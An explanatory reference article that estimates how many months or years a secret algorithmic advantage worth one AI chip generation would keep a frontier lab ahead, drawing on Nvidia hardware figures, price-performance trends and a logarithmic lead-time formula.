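# How many years of lead a one-hardware-generation algorithmic advantage would give a frontier AI lab

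## What a one-generation advantage means

An algorithmic advantage is a better way of training AI models that one company has and its competitors lack. Frontier labs, which train models at or near the highest capability of the day, get their chips from a handful of designers, so a lab that wants to pull ahead needs either more chips or better methods. A one-generation advantage is a secret method, or set of methods, worth as much as moving to the next generation of AI chips, roughly a two- to threefold gain. Estimates of how long this advantage would keep a lab ahead range from a few months to two or three years.

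Suppose two labs own the same number of the same chips, but one of them, the leader, has found a training method that cuts the computing needed for any given result by a factor of 2.5. The other lab, the rival, does not know the method. If both train for the same number of weeks, the leader gets a better model, about as good as the one the rival could have trained on the same number of next-generation chips. The leader's advantage in years is the time that passes before the rival has a model that good.

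### Compute and the capability curve

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI datacenters on the forum LessWrong, estimates in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* that GPT-4 took about 2×10²⁵ FLOP and GPT-4.5 about 3×10²⁶. More compute gives a better model, and the improvement follows a regular pattern. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, illustrated this with round numbers in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*: a $1 million model might solve 20% of some set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. In this example, each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points.

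A better method moves the whole line to the left, because every level of capability costs less. The size of the move is the compute multiplier, the factor by which the method cuts the compute needed for the same capability. With a 2x multiplier, the lab in Amodei's example gets its 40% for $5 million instead of $10 million. Other writers call this a compute-efficiency gain or a compute-equivalent gain. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, defines a 2x gain as reaching the same loss (average prediction error) with half the compute.

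The straight line can be written as

capability = a + b × log₁₀(m × C)

where C is training compute, m is the compute multiplier, and a and b fix the height and slope of the line. The product m × C is the effective compute. Since the logarithm turns a product into a sum, a multiplier adds the same amount, b × log₁₀(m), at every scale. For the leader's 2.5x the logarithm is about 0.4, so the line moves left by two fifths of a tenfold step. In Amodei's numbers the leader can reach 40% for $4 million, or spend the full $10 million and reach 48%, which would cost the rival $25 million. Amodei expects labs to spend the full sum, because a smarter model is worth more to them than a cheaper one.

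Software progress means better algorithms and data that lower the compute needed for a given capability. Many people call it algorithmic progress, but a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, argues that this name is misleading because much of the gain probably comes from data. The switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to the Transformers behind today's language models was software progress, and so is filtering bad text out of a training set.

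A 2.5x advantage can come from several small improvements instead of one discovery. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* splits the differences between labs into hardware efficiency, algorithmic efficiency and data quality. In its example, one lab runs its chips at 40% of their theoretical peak and another at 30%, so the first gets a third more operations from the same hardware. This raises training compute, not the compute multiplier, but if two labs have identical chips, the effect on the model is the same. Amodei says that every frontier lab regularly finds compute multipliers, often of about 1.2x, sometimes of 2x and occasionally of 10x. Five independent gains of 1.2x multiply to about 2.5x. These gains could also leak one at a time, in which case the leader's advantage would shrink gradually.

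Some methods change the slope of the line as well as moving it sideways. These are scale-dependent innovations, whose compute multiplier changes with the amount of training compute, usually growing. Epoch AI's newsletter cites experiments in which the Transformer's multiplier over the LSTM was 6.3x at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26x at 3×10¹⁶ FLOP. This doesn't matter between two labs with equal chips, but if such a method leaked to a rival with a tenth of the leader's chips, it would be worth less to the rival than to the leader.

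Distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, fits the picture badly for another reason. It can make a given capability many times cheaper to reach, but only up to about the level of the stronger model. So it helps a rival catch up but does little for a leader, who has no stronger model to learn from.

### Why chips and methods share a unit

A hardware generation is one step between successive AI chip designs, such as Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin. What a lab gets from a new generation is mostly better price-performance, the computing speed it can buy per dollar. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, showed how to put this gain and the gain from a better algorithm on one scale. In their model a lab invests i dollars, and hardware turns the dollars into a compute budget, b = f_h(i). Algorithms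 then turn the budget into performance, p = f_a(b). Put one inside the other and performance depends on money through both:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Pilz and colleagues leave the two functions general. If a dollar buys h operations, and a method with multiplier m makes each operation count m times, performance becomes a function of m × h × i, where i is the budget. Multiplying m by 2.5 then has the same effect as multiplying h or i by 2.5. In this sense, an algorithmic secret can be worth a generation of chips. Amodei makes the same point in passing when he says that new generations of hardware shift the curve just as new ideas do.

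A one-generation algorithmic advantage gives a lab as much effective compute as a new generation of chips, but the lab can use it on chips it already owns. New chips have to be manufactured and installed in a building with enough power. A rival with money can order the same chips, but nobody sells the secret method. New hardware also brings more fast memory, which a training method cannot. Nesov argues that the largest models run efficiently only on machines that link several terabytes of it together. By his figures, an eight-chip server of Nvidia's older hardware has between 0.6 and 1.4 terabytes, and a Blackwell rack has 14 to 20. One reply to him pointed out that DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, spreads a model over 320 older chips, so clever engineering may get around part of the limit. A leader with a secret 2.5x training advantage and old machines could therefore train a next-generation model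 and still struggle to serve it to many users.

### What counts as a lead

Lead time is how long after the leader a rival reaches the same capability. It is measured separately for each level of capability, so a leader can have a short lead time and never be overtaken. If the leader keeps improving and the rival always reaches each level five months later, the lead time stays at five months and the leader stays ahead. Pilz and colleagues describe something close to this among labs of unequal wealth. Better chips and algorithms let more and more companies reach an old level of performance, while the biggest spenders use the same improvements to reach the next level first.

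Lead time can be longer or shorter than the secrecy period, which is the time between a lab's first use of a method and its rivals' use of it. It can be longer because a rival that knows a method must still train a model with it, while the leader keeps improving its own models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) allows about three months for a new training run, even if a competitor understood a closed model's innovations on the day of release. Lead time can be shorter because a rival may catch up without this particular method, by finding others that give the same gain, buying more chips, or distilling the leader's model.

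Outsiders usually measure lead time by comparing released models. For example, they can compare when two labs first released a model that reached a given score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. But release dates depend on business decisions as well as technical progress. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024 and DeepSeek-V3 came out six months later, in December. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that Anthropic had trained Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier and that DeepSeek had trained V3 in November and December. He therefore described V3 as close to American models seven to ten months older. He also held that Sonnet was still notably ahead on many tests, in which case even ten months understates the lead. Amodei has an interest in that reading, but only the labs know when they trained their models.

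A lab's internal lead can also be longer than its public one because outsiders cannot score unreleased models. Amodei says labs spend part of their compute on larger models that are not ready for release. Epoch AI raises the possibility that the richest labs will reserve their most powerful models for themselves or chosen customers. That would hide their lead and protect it, since rivals cannot distill a model they cannot query. Rivals may also hold models back, in which case the public comparison could overstate or understate the lead.

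### Two answers

One answer is that the lead between the two labs would be two to three years. This assumes that the rival needs 2.5 times the effective compute and must get it from hardware. Nesov estimates that the price-performance of a whole datacenter improves about 2.2x every two years, so a 2.5x improvement would take a little more than two years. New hardware also takes time to deploy at scale. Nvidia's Blackwell racks came out in 2024, and Nesov dates the first gigawatt-scale systems built from them to 2026.

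The other answer is a few months, because the rival's researchers are improving algorithms too. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better pre-training algorithms alone double the field's effective compute about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. A rival improving at that rate would cover a factor of 2.5 in less than a year without buying more chips. The Epoch AI newsletter's best guess for all software progress is faster, around 10x a year, though its writer would not be surprised by anything from 2x to 50x. At 10x a year, the rival would close the gap in about five months.

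Both answers start from the same 2.5x advantage but differ on whether rivals' methods keep improving. If a rival's methods stay frozen while the leader keeps its secret, the rival catches up only as fast as hardware improves, which gives the longer answer. Hardly anyone expects a rival to stop improving completely, but the longer answer could still be partly right. Measured software progress may come largely from the leading labs' own secrets, and a lab without access to them would improve more slowly than the field as a whole.

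Nesov also questions the measurements. If a farm grows ten times more apples one year, ten times more oranges the next and ten times more pears the year after, he says, its fruit has not increased a thousandfold. He thinks most algorithmic gains similarly help the models of their day and stop applying a few years later. That is a serious problem for forecasts over a decade, but it matters less here, because a gain that lasts only a few years is still enough to close a gap of one hardware generation. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, several labs followed within months, some of them with several times less training compute. However, they were copying a new technique when it was least expensive and easiest to copy, so the example may make imitation look faster than it usually is.

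### Why the length of a lead matters

When DeepSeek released R1, its answer to o1, investors reacted by sending Nvidia's share price down about 17%. Amodei called the fall baffling because he argued that cheaper training leads labs to train smarter models, not to buy fewer chips. The labs' owners have a different reason to worry about competitors catching up. According to Epoch AI, research costs are the main reason AI companies are not yet profitable. A competitor that can reproduce a result within months avoids part of those costs.

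Governments that restrict chip exports are trying to lengthen a lead through hardware. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a June 2024 essay from Situational Awareness, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner guesses that American controls raise the cost of compute for Chinese labs perhaps threefold, and complains that American labs meanwhile leak algorithmic secrets worth the same factor. Methods may well be harder to guard than hardware. RAND, the policy research organisation, notes that algorithmic insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, so they are far harder to contain than a finished model's weights, the file of numbers that a thief would have to copy. Amodei still thinks the supply of chips decides the contest. Josephson's findings give him some support, because the largest algorithmic gains of the past took a great deal of compute to develop and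 test, so a country short of chips would also find fewer new methods.

The leader could also use the time to work on safety. Aschenbrenner writes that a lead of one to two years leaves a reasonable margin to get safety right, while one to two months leaves none. Pilz and colleagues argue that the biggest spenders will probably be the first to encounter dangerous capabilities, such as hacking. Until others catch up, these developers can test for the danger, warn governments, and use the stronger model to find and fix software flaws before others can exploit them with weaker models.

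## How much a new generation of chips adds

Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, has launched a new design about every two years since 2020. Each new chip is much faster than the last, but the gain per dollar is smaller, and labs get the new chips in large numbers only a year or two after launch. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and the latest gave the labs that use them more of an advantage in memory than in speed.

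### Speed per chip

AI chips process shorter numbers faster but less precisely, so a fair comparison has to use one number format. Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* uses BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI training. It gives 0.3×10¹⁵ operations a second for Nvidia's A100, 1×10¹⁵ for the H100 and 2.5×10¹⁵ for Blackwell. Nvidia's own figures are almost the same for the first two chips. It lists the A100 at 0.312×10¹⁵, and its specifications for the H100 work out at 0.99×10¹⁵. The research firm SemiAnalysis also gives 2.5×10¹⁵ for Blackwell.

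| Chip | Launch | Large-scale use | BF16 speed (10¹⁵ operations a second) | Step over previous chip | Memory per chip | All-in cost per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 2022 | 0.31 | – | 40 or 80 GB | – |
| H100 | 2022 | 2024 | 0.99 | 3.2x | 80 GB | about $45,000 |
| Blackwell (GB200) | 2024 | 2026 | 2.5 | 2.5x | 186 GB | about $55,000 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 2027–28 (forecast) | 4.0 | 1.6x | 288 GB | – |

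The costs and the years of large-scale use are Nesov's estimates. The costs cover the whole datacenter, not just the chip. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 A100s, and labs trained Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 in 2024 on systems of about 100,000 H100s. OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, should have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026.

Part of Blackwell's 2.5x speedup comes from using more silicon. Nvidia packages two pieces of silicon together and sells them as one Blackwell chip, whereas an H100 has one piece. Each Blackwell piece is only about 1.25 times as fast as an H100, and the buyer pays for both.

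Nvidia's headline speeds are also hard to compare. The figures for the H100 and Blackwell assume sparsity, a feature that lets the chip skip zeros. Nvidia (2024) notes that speeds are half as high without it. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, write that nobody used the original version of this feature, because it meant cutting connections out of a model and training it again. Nvidia gives Rubin's training speeds without sparsity, so its headline BF16 figure is 5×10¹⁵ for Blackwell and 4×10¹⁵ for Rubin, which makes the newer chip look slower. The table uses speeds without sparsity throughout.

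Rubin's 1.6x step looks small because Nvidia put most of the improvement into shorter number formats. In FP8, an 8-bit format, Rubin runs at 17.5×10¹⁵ operations a second against Blackwell's 5×10¹⁵, a 3.5x step. Switching from BF16 to FP8 doubles the speed of an H100 or a Blackwell chip, but it makes Rubin 4.4 times as fast. Nesov therefore assumes that labs will train even their largest models in FP8. If some labs struggle to do this without making their models worse, knowing how would be an algorithmic advantage worth up to 4.4x on Rubin, which is more than a hardware generation.

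The gains in Nvidia's marketing are more consistent across generations. The company claims up to 4x faster training for the H100 over the A100, 4x for Blackwell over the H100, and the same training job on a quarter as many chips for Rubin. These are Nvidia's own projections, and they can exceed the gain in raw speed because they include faster memory and better links between chips. A lab that could use all of these improvements would gain more than the table shows.

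### Speed per dollar

A lab with a fixed budget cannot replace each old chip with a new one, because new chips cost more. Nesov estimates that a system of 100,000 H100s costs $4–5 billion including networking, buildings and power supply, or about $45,000 per chip. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips costs about $4 million on the same basis, or about $55,000 per chip. A Blackwell chip costs about 1.2 times as much as an H100 and is 2.5 times as fast, so each dollar buys about twice the computing speed.

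Nesov counts two years between these systems, which makes the improvement about 1.42x a year. He compares this with Epoch AI's estimate of the long-run trend, 1.39x a year after inflation. The comparison is rough because Epoch's trend is for 32-bit arithmetic and Nesov doesn't mention inflation in his own calculation. His other estimate, 2.2x every two years, is a little higher. All of these figures imply a gain of about 2x per dollar per generation.

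Frontier labs have increased their training compute much faster than this, but mostly by spending more. For example, the planned Abilene site would have about 11 times the computing speed of a 100,000-chip H100 system. About 2x of that comes from better price-performance, and the other 5.5x comes from raising the budget from about $4.5 billion to about $25 billion.

Rubin's gain per dollar depends heavily on the number format. Ibarra and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimate that owning and running a Rubin chip costs $3.57 an hour, compared with $1.84 for the first Blackwell version, the GB200. Rubin therefore costs 1.9 times as much but is 1.6 times as fast in BF16, so a lab that kept training in BF16 would get slightly less compute per dollar than with the GB200. In FP8 it would get about 1.8 times as much. Nesov also reaches 1.8x starting from the cost of a gigawatt datacenter, though he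 uses the 4-bit speeds.

The comparison also depends on the version of Blackwell. The later GB300 costs $2.36 an hour by the same estimate and has the same BF16 and FP8 speeds as the GB200, so Rubin's FP8 gain over it is about 2.3x per dollar. But the GB300 is faster in 4-bit arithmetic, and in the standard industry test results in Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks*, it trained models up to 1.6 times as fast as the same number of GB200s. A lab can therefore get a good part of a generation's improvement without waiting for the next generation.

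Electricity is a separate limit, because a lab with a fixed power supply cannot simply add racks. Nesov puts a GB200 rack at 140 kilowatts and a Rubin rack at 225. Both have 72 chips, so per megawatt Rubin is no faster than the GB200 in BF16 and about 2.2 times as fast in FP8.

Price-performance can also improve without a new chip, because Nvidia's large profit on each chip leaves room for price cuts. In an exchange under *Slowdown After 2028*, one commenter expected these profits to shrink and datacenters to become 30–60% cheaper. Nesov accepted 60% as an upper limit. A cut that large would let a lab buy 2.5 times as much computing for the same money, as much as a new generation of chips adds. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI already got about 30% off its computing costs because suppliers feared it would buy Google's chips, before it had used any. At that discount, a dollar buys about 1.4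 times as much computing, which is a year of the usual trend.

### Early measurements of Rubin

The few independent measurements of Rubin so far cover inference (running a finished model) rather than training. In July 2026, CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, published results from a pre-production Rubin rack running DeepSeek-R1. It claimed the rack produced ten times as many tokens (words or pieces of words) per megawatt as Blackwell.

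Ibarra and colleagues could not verify the Rubin results, but they faulted CoreWeave for comparing Rubin with a GB200 running 2025 software. When Ibarra's team used its own July 2026 benchmarks of Blackwell instead, Rubin's advantage was smaller and depended on how fast each user received an answer. Rubin produced about twice as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300 at speeds up to 100 tokens a second per user, and about four times as many at 200.

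Rubin's tokens were about 1.5 times cheaper than the GB200's at speeds up to 100 tokens a second, and 3 times cheaper at 200 to 250. Even the "fast mode" of the leading models reportedly delivered only about 100 tokens a second at the time, so 1.5x is the more realistic saving for ordinary use, at least on this model.

The choice of Blackwell software matters so much because engineers keep finding ways to run old chips faster. Nvidia reports that the GB300 produced up to 2.7 times as many tokens in one test as it had six months earlier. This gain came from software alone and is as large as the gain from a new hardware generation. Rubin will probably improve after launch too, so its eventual lead may be larger than the July results show.

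CoreWeave's choice of model may also understate the gain. Rubin's extra memory helps most with models that have several trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and CoreWeave used DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion. Nvidia has since claimed much larger gains on long coding tasks, up to 30 times the GB300's output per megawatt. Nvidia's results on the same test were still awaiting review when IT Brief New Zealand reported them.

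### From launch to a working datacenter

A chip's launch date is a poor guide to when a lab can use it at scale. The lab has to wait for the new design, for manufacturers to build enough complete systems, and for its own share of them.

Nvidia's new chip designs have come about two years apart. An A100 datasheet is dated June 2020 (Nvidia, 2020), and the H100 followed in 2022. The server company AMAX (2024) published Blackwell's specifications on 18 March 2024, and the cloud company Lambda offers Rubin from the second half of 2026. Nesov expects a larger version, Rubin Ultra, in 2027 and the next design, Feynman, in 2028.

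Nesov estimates that cloud companies first rent out a new system six to nine months after the first deliveries, then need another 12 to 18 months to install enough of them for a lab with a large user base. He thinks this delay is normal for new chips, because factories and construction crews cannot produce everything at once. The first fifth of the systems arrives well before the rest, so a lab can start training on new chips long before it has enough to serve all its users.

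Software can add to the delay. Ibarra and colleagues write that engineers had to rewrite the low-level code for Blackwell from scratch because code for the H100 would not run on it. Rubin can reuse Blackwell's code, and its racks are easier to assemble, so Ibarra and colleagues expect Rubin to spread much faster. Feynman will need new code again.

How long a lab waits depends on its contracts and on how many users it has. According to Nesov, SemiAnalysis estimated that OpenAI needed 1.4 gigawatts of computing in September 2025 just to serve its users. The large Blackwell sites he knew of in late 2025 were 200 megawatts at Abilene and 300 megawatts at Microsoft's datacenters. xAI had fewer users and needed fewer racks. He therefore expected that if both labs had finished training a model of about 6 trillion parameters, xAI could serve it to everyone in early 2026, while OpenAI would have to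 wait or ration access.

Nvidia announced Blackwell in March 2024, but customers could not rent the new racks in useful numbers until spring 2025. Nesov expected Abilene to reach one gigawatt around summer 2026. If construction kept to his dates, Blackwell took about 27 months to go from announcement to large-scale use. Counting from the H100's launch in 2022, the total is a little over four years.

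Labs had very large H100 systems in 2024 and should have very large Blackwell systems in 2026. That gap is two years, the same as between the launches, rather than four, because the H100 was also late to reach large-scale use. The delay moves every generation back by a similar amount, so it mostly cancels out. It matters more for a rival that unexpectedly needs extra computing, because other buyers are already ahead of it in the queue for chips.

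### Memory and the size of the model

A chip has to read a model's parameters from memory to produce each token, and the largest models do not fit on one chip. Engineers split them across a group of chips joined by very fast links, so the group's total memory matters as well as the speed of each chip. A GB200 rack has about 20 times the memory of an eight-chip H100 server.

If a model does not fit in one group, it can run across several, but each token then has to pass through them in turn. Nesov calculated how large a model can get before this becomes too slow. He assumed that each user should get up to 80 tokens a second and that speculative decoding lets the system produce about three tokens per pass through the model, so each pass can take 37.5 milliseconds. He also assumed that half the memory holds the model and the other half holds the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for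 each conversation.

A GB200 chip takes 24 milliseconds to read all of its memory. With the model spread over several racks, reading the parameters takes 12 milliseconds per rack, and reading the notes takes 12 milliseconds however many racks there are. Two racks need 36 milliseconds, which is just fast enough, and three need 48, which is too slow. Half the memory of two racks is about 14 terabytes, so at half a byte per parameter, the model can have at most about 27 trillion parameters.

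The same calculation for H100 servers gives 1.3 trillion. Blackwell can therefore serve a model about 20 times as large at the same pace, although it is only 2.5 times as fast as the H100.

Adding memory does not always raise the limit. Nvidia's GB300 rack has 20 terabytes of memory but reads it no faster than the GB200 does. Reading one rack's memory therefore takes 36 milliseconds, and the limit falls to 20 trillion parameters. Rubin has about as much memory as the GB300 and reads it more than twice as fast, so a model can run across four racks and have up to 83 trillion parameters. Nesov based the Rubin figures on 22 terabytes a second per chip, which Tom's Hardware also reported. Nvidia now lists 19.2, which still allows four racks but leaves no spare time.

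These limits are not strict. DeepSeek's 320-chip system has about 25 terabytes of memory, although Nesov doubts that this method would suit the largest models. A lab can also serve a large model slowly, at a high price, or to only a few customers. Size matters only if larger models are better, which depends on having enough compute and data to train them.

### The Ironwood case

Nesov's best-known example of a hardware advantage involves memory more than speed. In late 2025, he argued that Google's newest chip, Ironwood, would let Google and Anthropic serve very large models about two years before OpenAI could.

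Nesov started from what each lab could already serve to all its users. Google probably used its older Trillium chips, with 8 terabytes of memory per linked group, and Anthropic used Amazon's Trainium 2 Ultra, with 6. Both could run models with several trillion parameters. OpenAI mostly had eight-chip Nvidia servers, and Nesov thought this was why it kept GPT-5 small. He expected OpenAI to catch up in mid to late 2026, when it would have enough Blackwell racks.

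But Google was building gigawatts of Ironwood in the same year, for itself and for Anthropic. Each Ironwood chip has 192 gigabytes of memory, according to TechPowerUp, and the smallest pod links 256 chips, so that pod has about 49 terabytes. *Musings on reported cost of compute Oct 2025* (2025) estimates that Anthropic would have one gigawatt of chips with 49 terabytes per group in 2026 if its new contract was for Ironwood, while OpenAI would have one gigawatt at Abilene with 14 to 20 terabytes per group.

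Nesov thought this would let Google and Anthropic offer models with tens of trillions of parameters at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Nvidia's competing system, Rubin Ultra, would have about 150 terabytes of memory and was due in 2027. Nesov assumed a delay about as long as Blackwell's and estimated late 2028 or 2029 instead. On that estimate, OpenAI would be about two years behind unless it could get TPUs or something equivalent.

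Nesov's later estimates make this gap look much smaller. In 2026 he estimated that labs could afford to train models of up to about 10 trillion parameters that year and 30 trillion in 2027. Two GB200 racks can serve a model with 27 trillion parameters, and four ordinary Rubin racks can serve one with 83 trillion, so Nvidia's customers would have enough memory in both years without waiting for Rubin Ultra.

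This estimate assumes that labs have enough of a new system one year after its release, but the Ironwood argument assumed two years. If it takes two years, OpenAI would still depend on Blackwell in 2027, and a 30-trillion-parameter model would be slightly too large for Blackwell. OpenAI could still train a somewhat smaller model or accept slower answers.

OpenAI also had other options. SemiAnalysis reports that Google had begun selling TPUs to outside customers, starting with Anthropic, and might sell them to OpenAI too. OpenAI has also designed its own inference chip, Jalapeño, with the same type of memory as Rubin. SemiAnalysis tested it in the lab with OpenAI's engineers and found that it produced more tokens per megawatt than any other chip in the comparison. But Jalapeño still has to go through the same slow build-out as Blackwell, so it would not have closed a gap in 2026 by itself.

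## Turning a compute multiple into years

Converting a compute multiple into a lead time requires knowing how fast the rival's effective compute grows. The lead ranges from a few months if that growth is fast to two to three years if it is slow.

### The formula

Let M be the leader's compute multiplier, and let R be the rival's effective compute on the day the leader starts using its secret method. Both labs own the same chips, so the leader has M × R. If the rival's effective compute grows by a factor of g every year, it reaches R × gᵀ after T years. The rival matches the leader's starting point when

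R × gᵀ = M × R

R cancels out, so the size of the two labs makes no difference. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the lead time:

T = ln M / ln g

For example, if M is 4 and the rival doubles its effective compute every year, T is two years.

If the leader's effective compute also grows g-fold a year, it has M × R × gᵗ after t years, and the rival reaches that level T years later. The lead stays at T years as long as M and g don't change. Epoch AI reasons similarly that if one lab has ten times another's compute, a trick that helps both equally leaves the gap at tenfold. The writer guesses, without much confidence, that the capability gap between American and Chinese labs has stayed about the same because the compute gap has.

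Because the formula uses logarithms, the years of lead from separate advantages add together. Five secret gains of 1.2x each multiply to about 2.5x. Against a rival growing 1.4x a year, each gain is worth about six and a half months, and all five are worth 2.7 years. The logarithm also means that an error in estimating M has a limited effect on the lead. If the leader's true multiplier is 5x instead of 2.5x, the lead grows by the time the rival takes to double its effective compute.

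The formula treats a method worth 2.5x as equal to 2.5 times as many chips. *Compute Multipliers* (2023) argues that it is usually worth slightly more, because chips in a larger cluster spend more time waiting for each other. In its example, a cluster with 20% more chips is only 18% faster. If each further 20% increase in chips also added only 18% more speed, the rival would need about 2.7 times as many chips to match the leader's method. The 18% is illustrative, not measured, so the calculations below ignore this loss.

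A leader could also use its method to finish the same model sooner instead of training a better one. Nesov assumes that a frontier training run lasts about 3.5 months. A method that makes compute 2.5 times as effective would cut this to six weeks, which puts the leader only two months ahead.

### Two routes to two or three years

The rival could wait for better chips. Very large systems built on successive chip generations have arrived about two years apart, so a rival that already runs the current chips at full scale would wait about two years. If the leader instead finds its method on the day Nvidia announces a new design, and that design takes as long to reach large-scale use as Blackwell did, the rival would wait 27 months for the chips. It would then need perhaps three more months to train a model on them, for a total of two and a half years.

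Labs don't switch to each new generation all at once, though. Epoch AI measured how long each chip design stayed in use at the frontier, from its release to the publication of the last model trained on it that ranked among the ten largest of its time. The five designs it counted from Nvidia's V100 onwards lasted a median of 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. That is nearly two generations, so a rival that kept its chips until they were no longer used at the frontier could wait more than two years to upgrade. The sample is small, and using publication dates slightly overstates the lifespans.

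New chips also arrive in jumps. Each generation gives about 2x more computing per dollar, which is enough to offset a 2x algorithmic advantage but leaves a rival 20% short against a 2.5x advantage. If that rival could only wait for better chips, it would need a second generation, which would take another two years.

Averaging the jumps into a yearly rate gives a simpler estimate. If the rival's budget stays constant and price-performance improves 1.4x a year, the rival's compute also grows 1.4x a year, so g is 1.4. A 2x edge then lasts ln 2 / ln 1.4, or 2.1 years, and a 2.5x edge lasts 2.7 years. A 3x edge, the top of the range for a one-generation advantage, lasts 3.3 years.

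In the discussion under *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov calculates that a 60% price cut, the most he thinks lower chip profits could bring, would save 2.8 years of progress at 1.4x a year. A 2.5x method would save about as much time, but every buyer would get the price cut.

The estimate of two to three years is based on the assumptions that the rival's budget is fixed, its methods don't improve, the leader's multiplier stays constant, and the secret never leaks. Dropping any one of them changes the estimate, though some matter far more than others.

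### A rival that spends more

Frontier labs have increased their budgets. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, the computing speed of the largest training systems grew about 160x, or 3.55x a year, from the one OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2022 to the one planned at Abilene for 2026. Larger budgets accounted for a factor of about 2.35 a year between 2024 and 2026.

One commenter on the post checked this using chip supply instead of money. He expected the next three years to bring 1.35x a year from faster chips of the same area, 1.65x from more chip production, and 1.5x from labs using a larger share of all chips in a single run. Together these come to about 3.4x a year, close to Nesov's figure.

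With g at 3.55, a 2.5x edge lasts 0.72 years, or just under nine months. A rival can close the gap without discovering anything if it keeps increasing its spending as fast as frontier labs have so far, but that is expensive. At Abilene's estimated cost of about $25 billion, matching a 2.5x method immediately would require about another $37 billion, and the rival would still have to wait for the chips.

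### A rival whose methods improve

The rival's researchers will also find better methods. A common estimate is that software progress multiplies effective compute by about 3 a year, though *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns that the estimates behind this figure, which range from about 3x to 4x, measure different things. If the rival gets 3x from software and 3.55x from compute, its effective compute grows about 10.7x a year, and a 2.5x edge lasts 4.6 months.

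| Where the rival's growth comes from | Yearly growth (g) | M = 2 | M = 2.5 | M = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance only | 1.4x | 2.1 years | 2.7 years | 6.8 years |
| Price-performance and more spending | 3.55x | 6.6 months | 8.7 months | 1.8 years |
| Price-performance and software | 4.2x | 5.8 months | 7.7 months | 1.6 years |
| Price-performance, spending and software | 10.7x | 3.5 months | 4.6 months | 11.7 months |

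*Lead time, calculated as ln M / ln g. This table is this reference's own arithmetic.*

A rival with a fixed budget can still catch up in under eight months if its methods improve 3x a year. Software progress shortens the lead slightly more than extra spending does and doesn't require investors. The longest leads in the table occur only if the rival makes no software progress.

Even a tenfold advantage lasts only about a year against a rival that grows on all three fronts. Epoch AI describes a roughly tenfold difference in compute between frontier labs and their poorer competitors. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch's writer thinks that distillation probably narrows such a gap severalfold without closing it. If distillation cut an effective gap from 10x to 3x, the lead would fall from almost a year to under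 six months.

A separate estimate of the rival's growth uses time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share training methods, so differences between them come mostly from compute. Across both families, time horizon rose roughly as compute to the power 0.45, so ten times the compute gave a time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

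Time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, or about 3.3x a year. With an exponent of 0.45 relating time horizon to effective compute, that growth requires roughly 14x more effective compute each year. Training compute grew about 4x a year, and Whitfill and colleagues attribute the remaining 3.5x to software, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.9x to 37x. If the rival's training compute grows 3.55x a year, the low end of that interval gives a lead of 5.7 months and the high end gives 2.3 months, so the lead is a few months across the whole range.

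With the same exponent, a 2.5x advantage means the leader's model could complete tasks about 1.5 times as long as the rival's, such as a 90-minute task instead of a one-hour one. If task length doubles every seven months, the rival makes up that difference in a little over four months.

### A multiplier that changes

Some secret methods give a larger compute multiplier as models get bigger. In the Transformer experiments, the multiplier grew about fourfold for 30 times the compute. If the leader's multiplier grew at that rate and its training runs grew 3.55x a year, a 2.5x edge would become about 4.2x after a year. The lead over the fastest-growing rival in the table would rise from 4.6 months to 7.3. This extrapolation is speculative because the experiments were very small by frontier-lab standards and most methods are less important than the Transformer.

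An edge can also shrink without any leak, because the rival may find its own improvements more easily than the leader finds new ones. Whitfill and colleagues describe research with an equation that economists use for the discovery of ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the compute multiplier that a lab's methods have built up, E is the compute it spends on experiments, and λ and β are positive constants. The A^(1−β) term reflects that each further percentage gain gets harder as A rises, because researchers find the easiest ideas first.

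The equation implies that A^β rises at a rate that depends only on E. If two competing labs run equally large experiments, the difference between their values of A^β stays fixed while both values grow, so the ratio between the values falls towards 1. Whitfill and colleagues don't apply the equation to competing labs.

If β is set to 1 for simplicity, and the rival starts at 1 and the leader at 2.5, then by the time the rival's methods have improved threefold, the rival is at 3 and the leader is at 4.5. The leader's edge has shrunk from 2.5x to 1.5x, which is worth about two months instead of 4.6. In their model, a lab's software progress returns to its long-run path with a half-life of months at today's growth rates, so the advantage from one lucky discovery would fade at about that speed. A leader whose better researchers keep finding methods faster than the rival would not lose its edge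 this way.

### A secret that gets out

If the method leaks, the rival can close the gap by training a model with it, which takes about three months, instead of relying only on its own progress. The lead therefore lasts for T from the formula or for the secrecy period plus three months, whichever is shorter.

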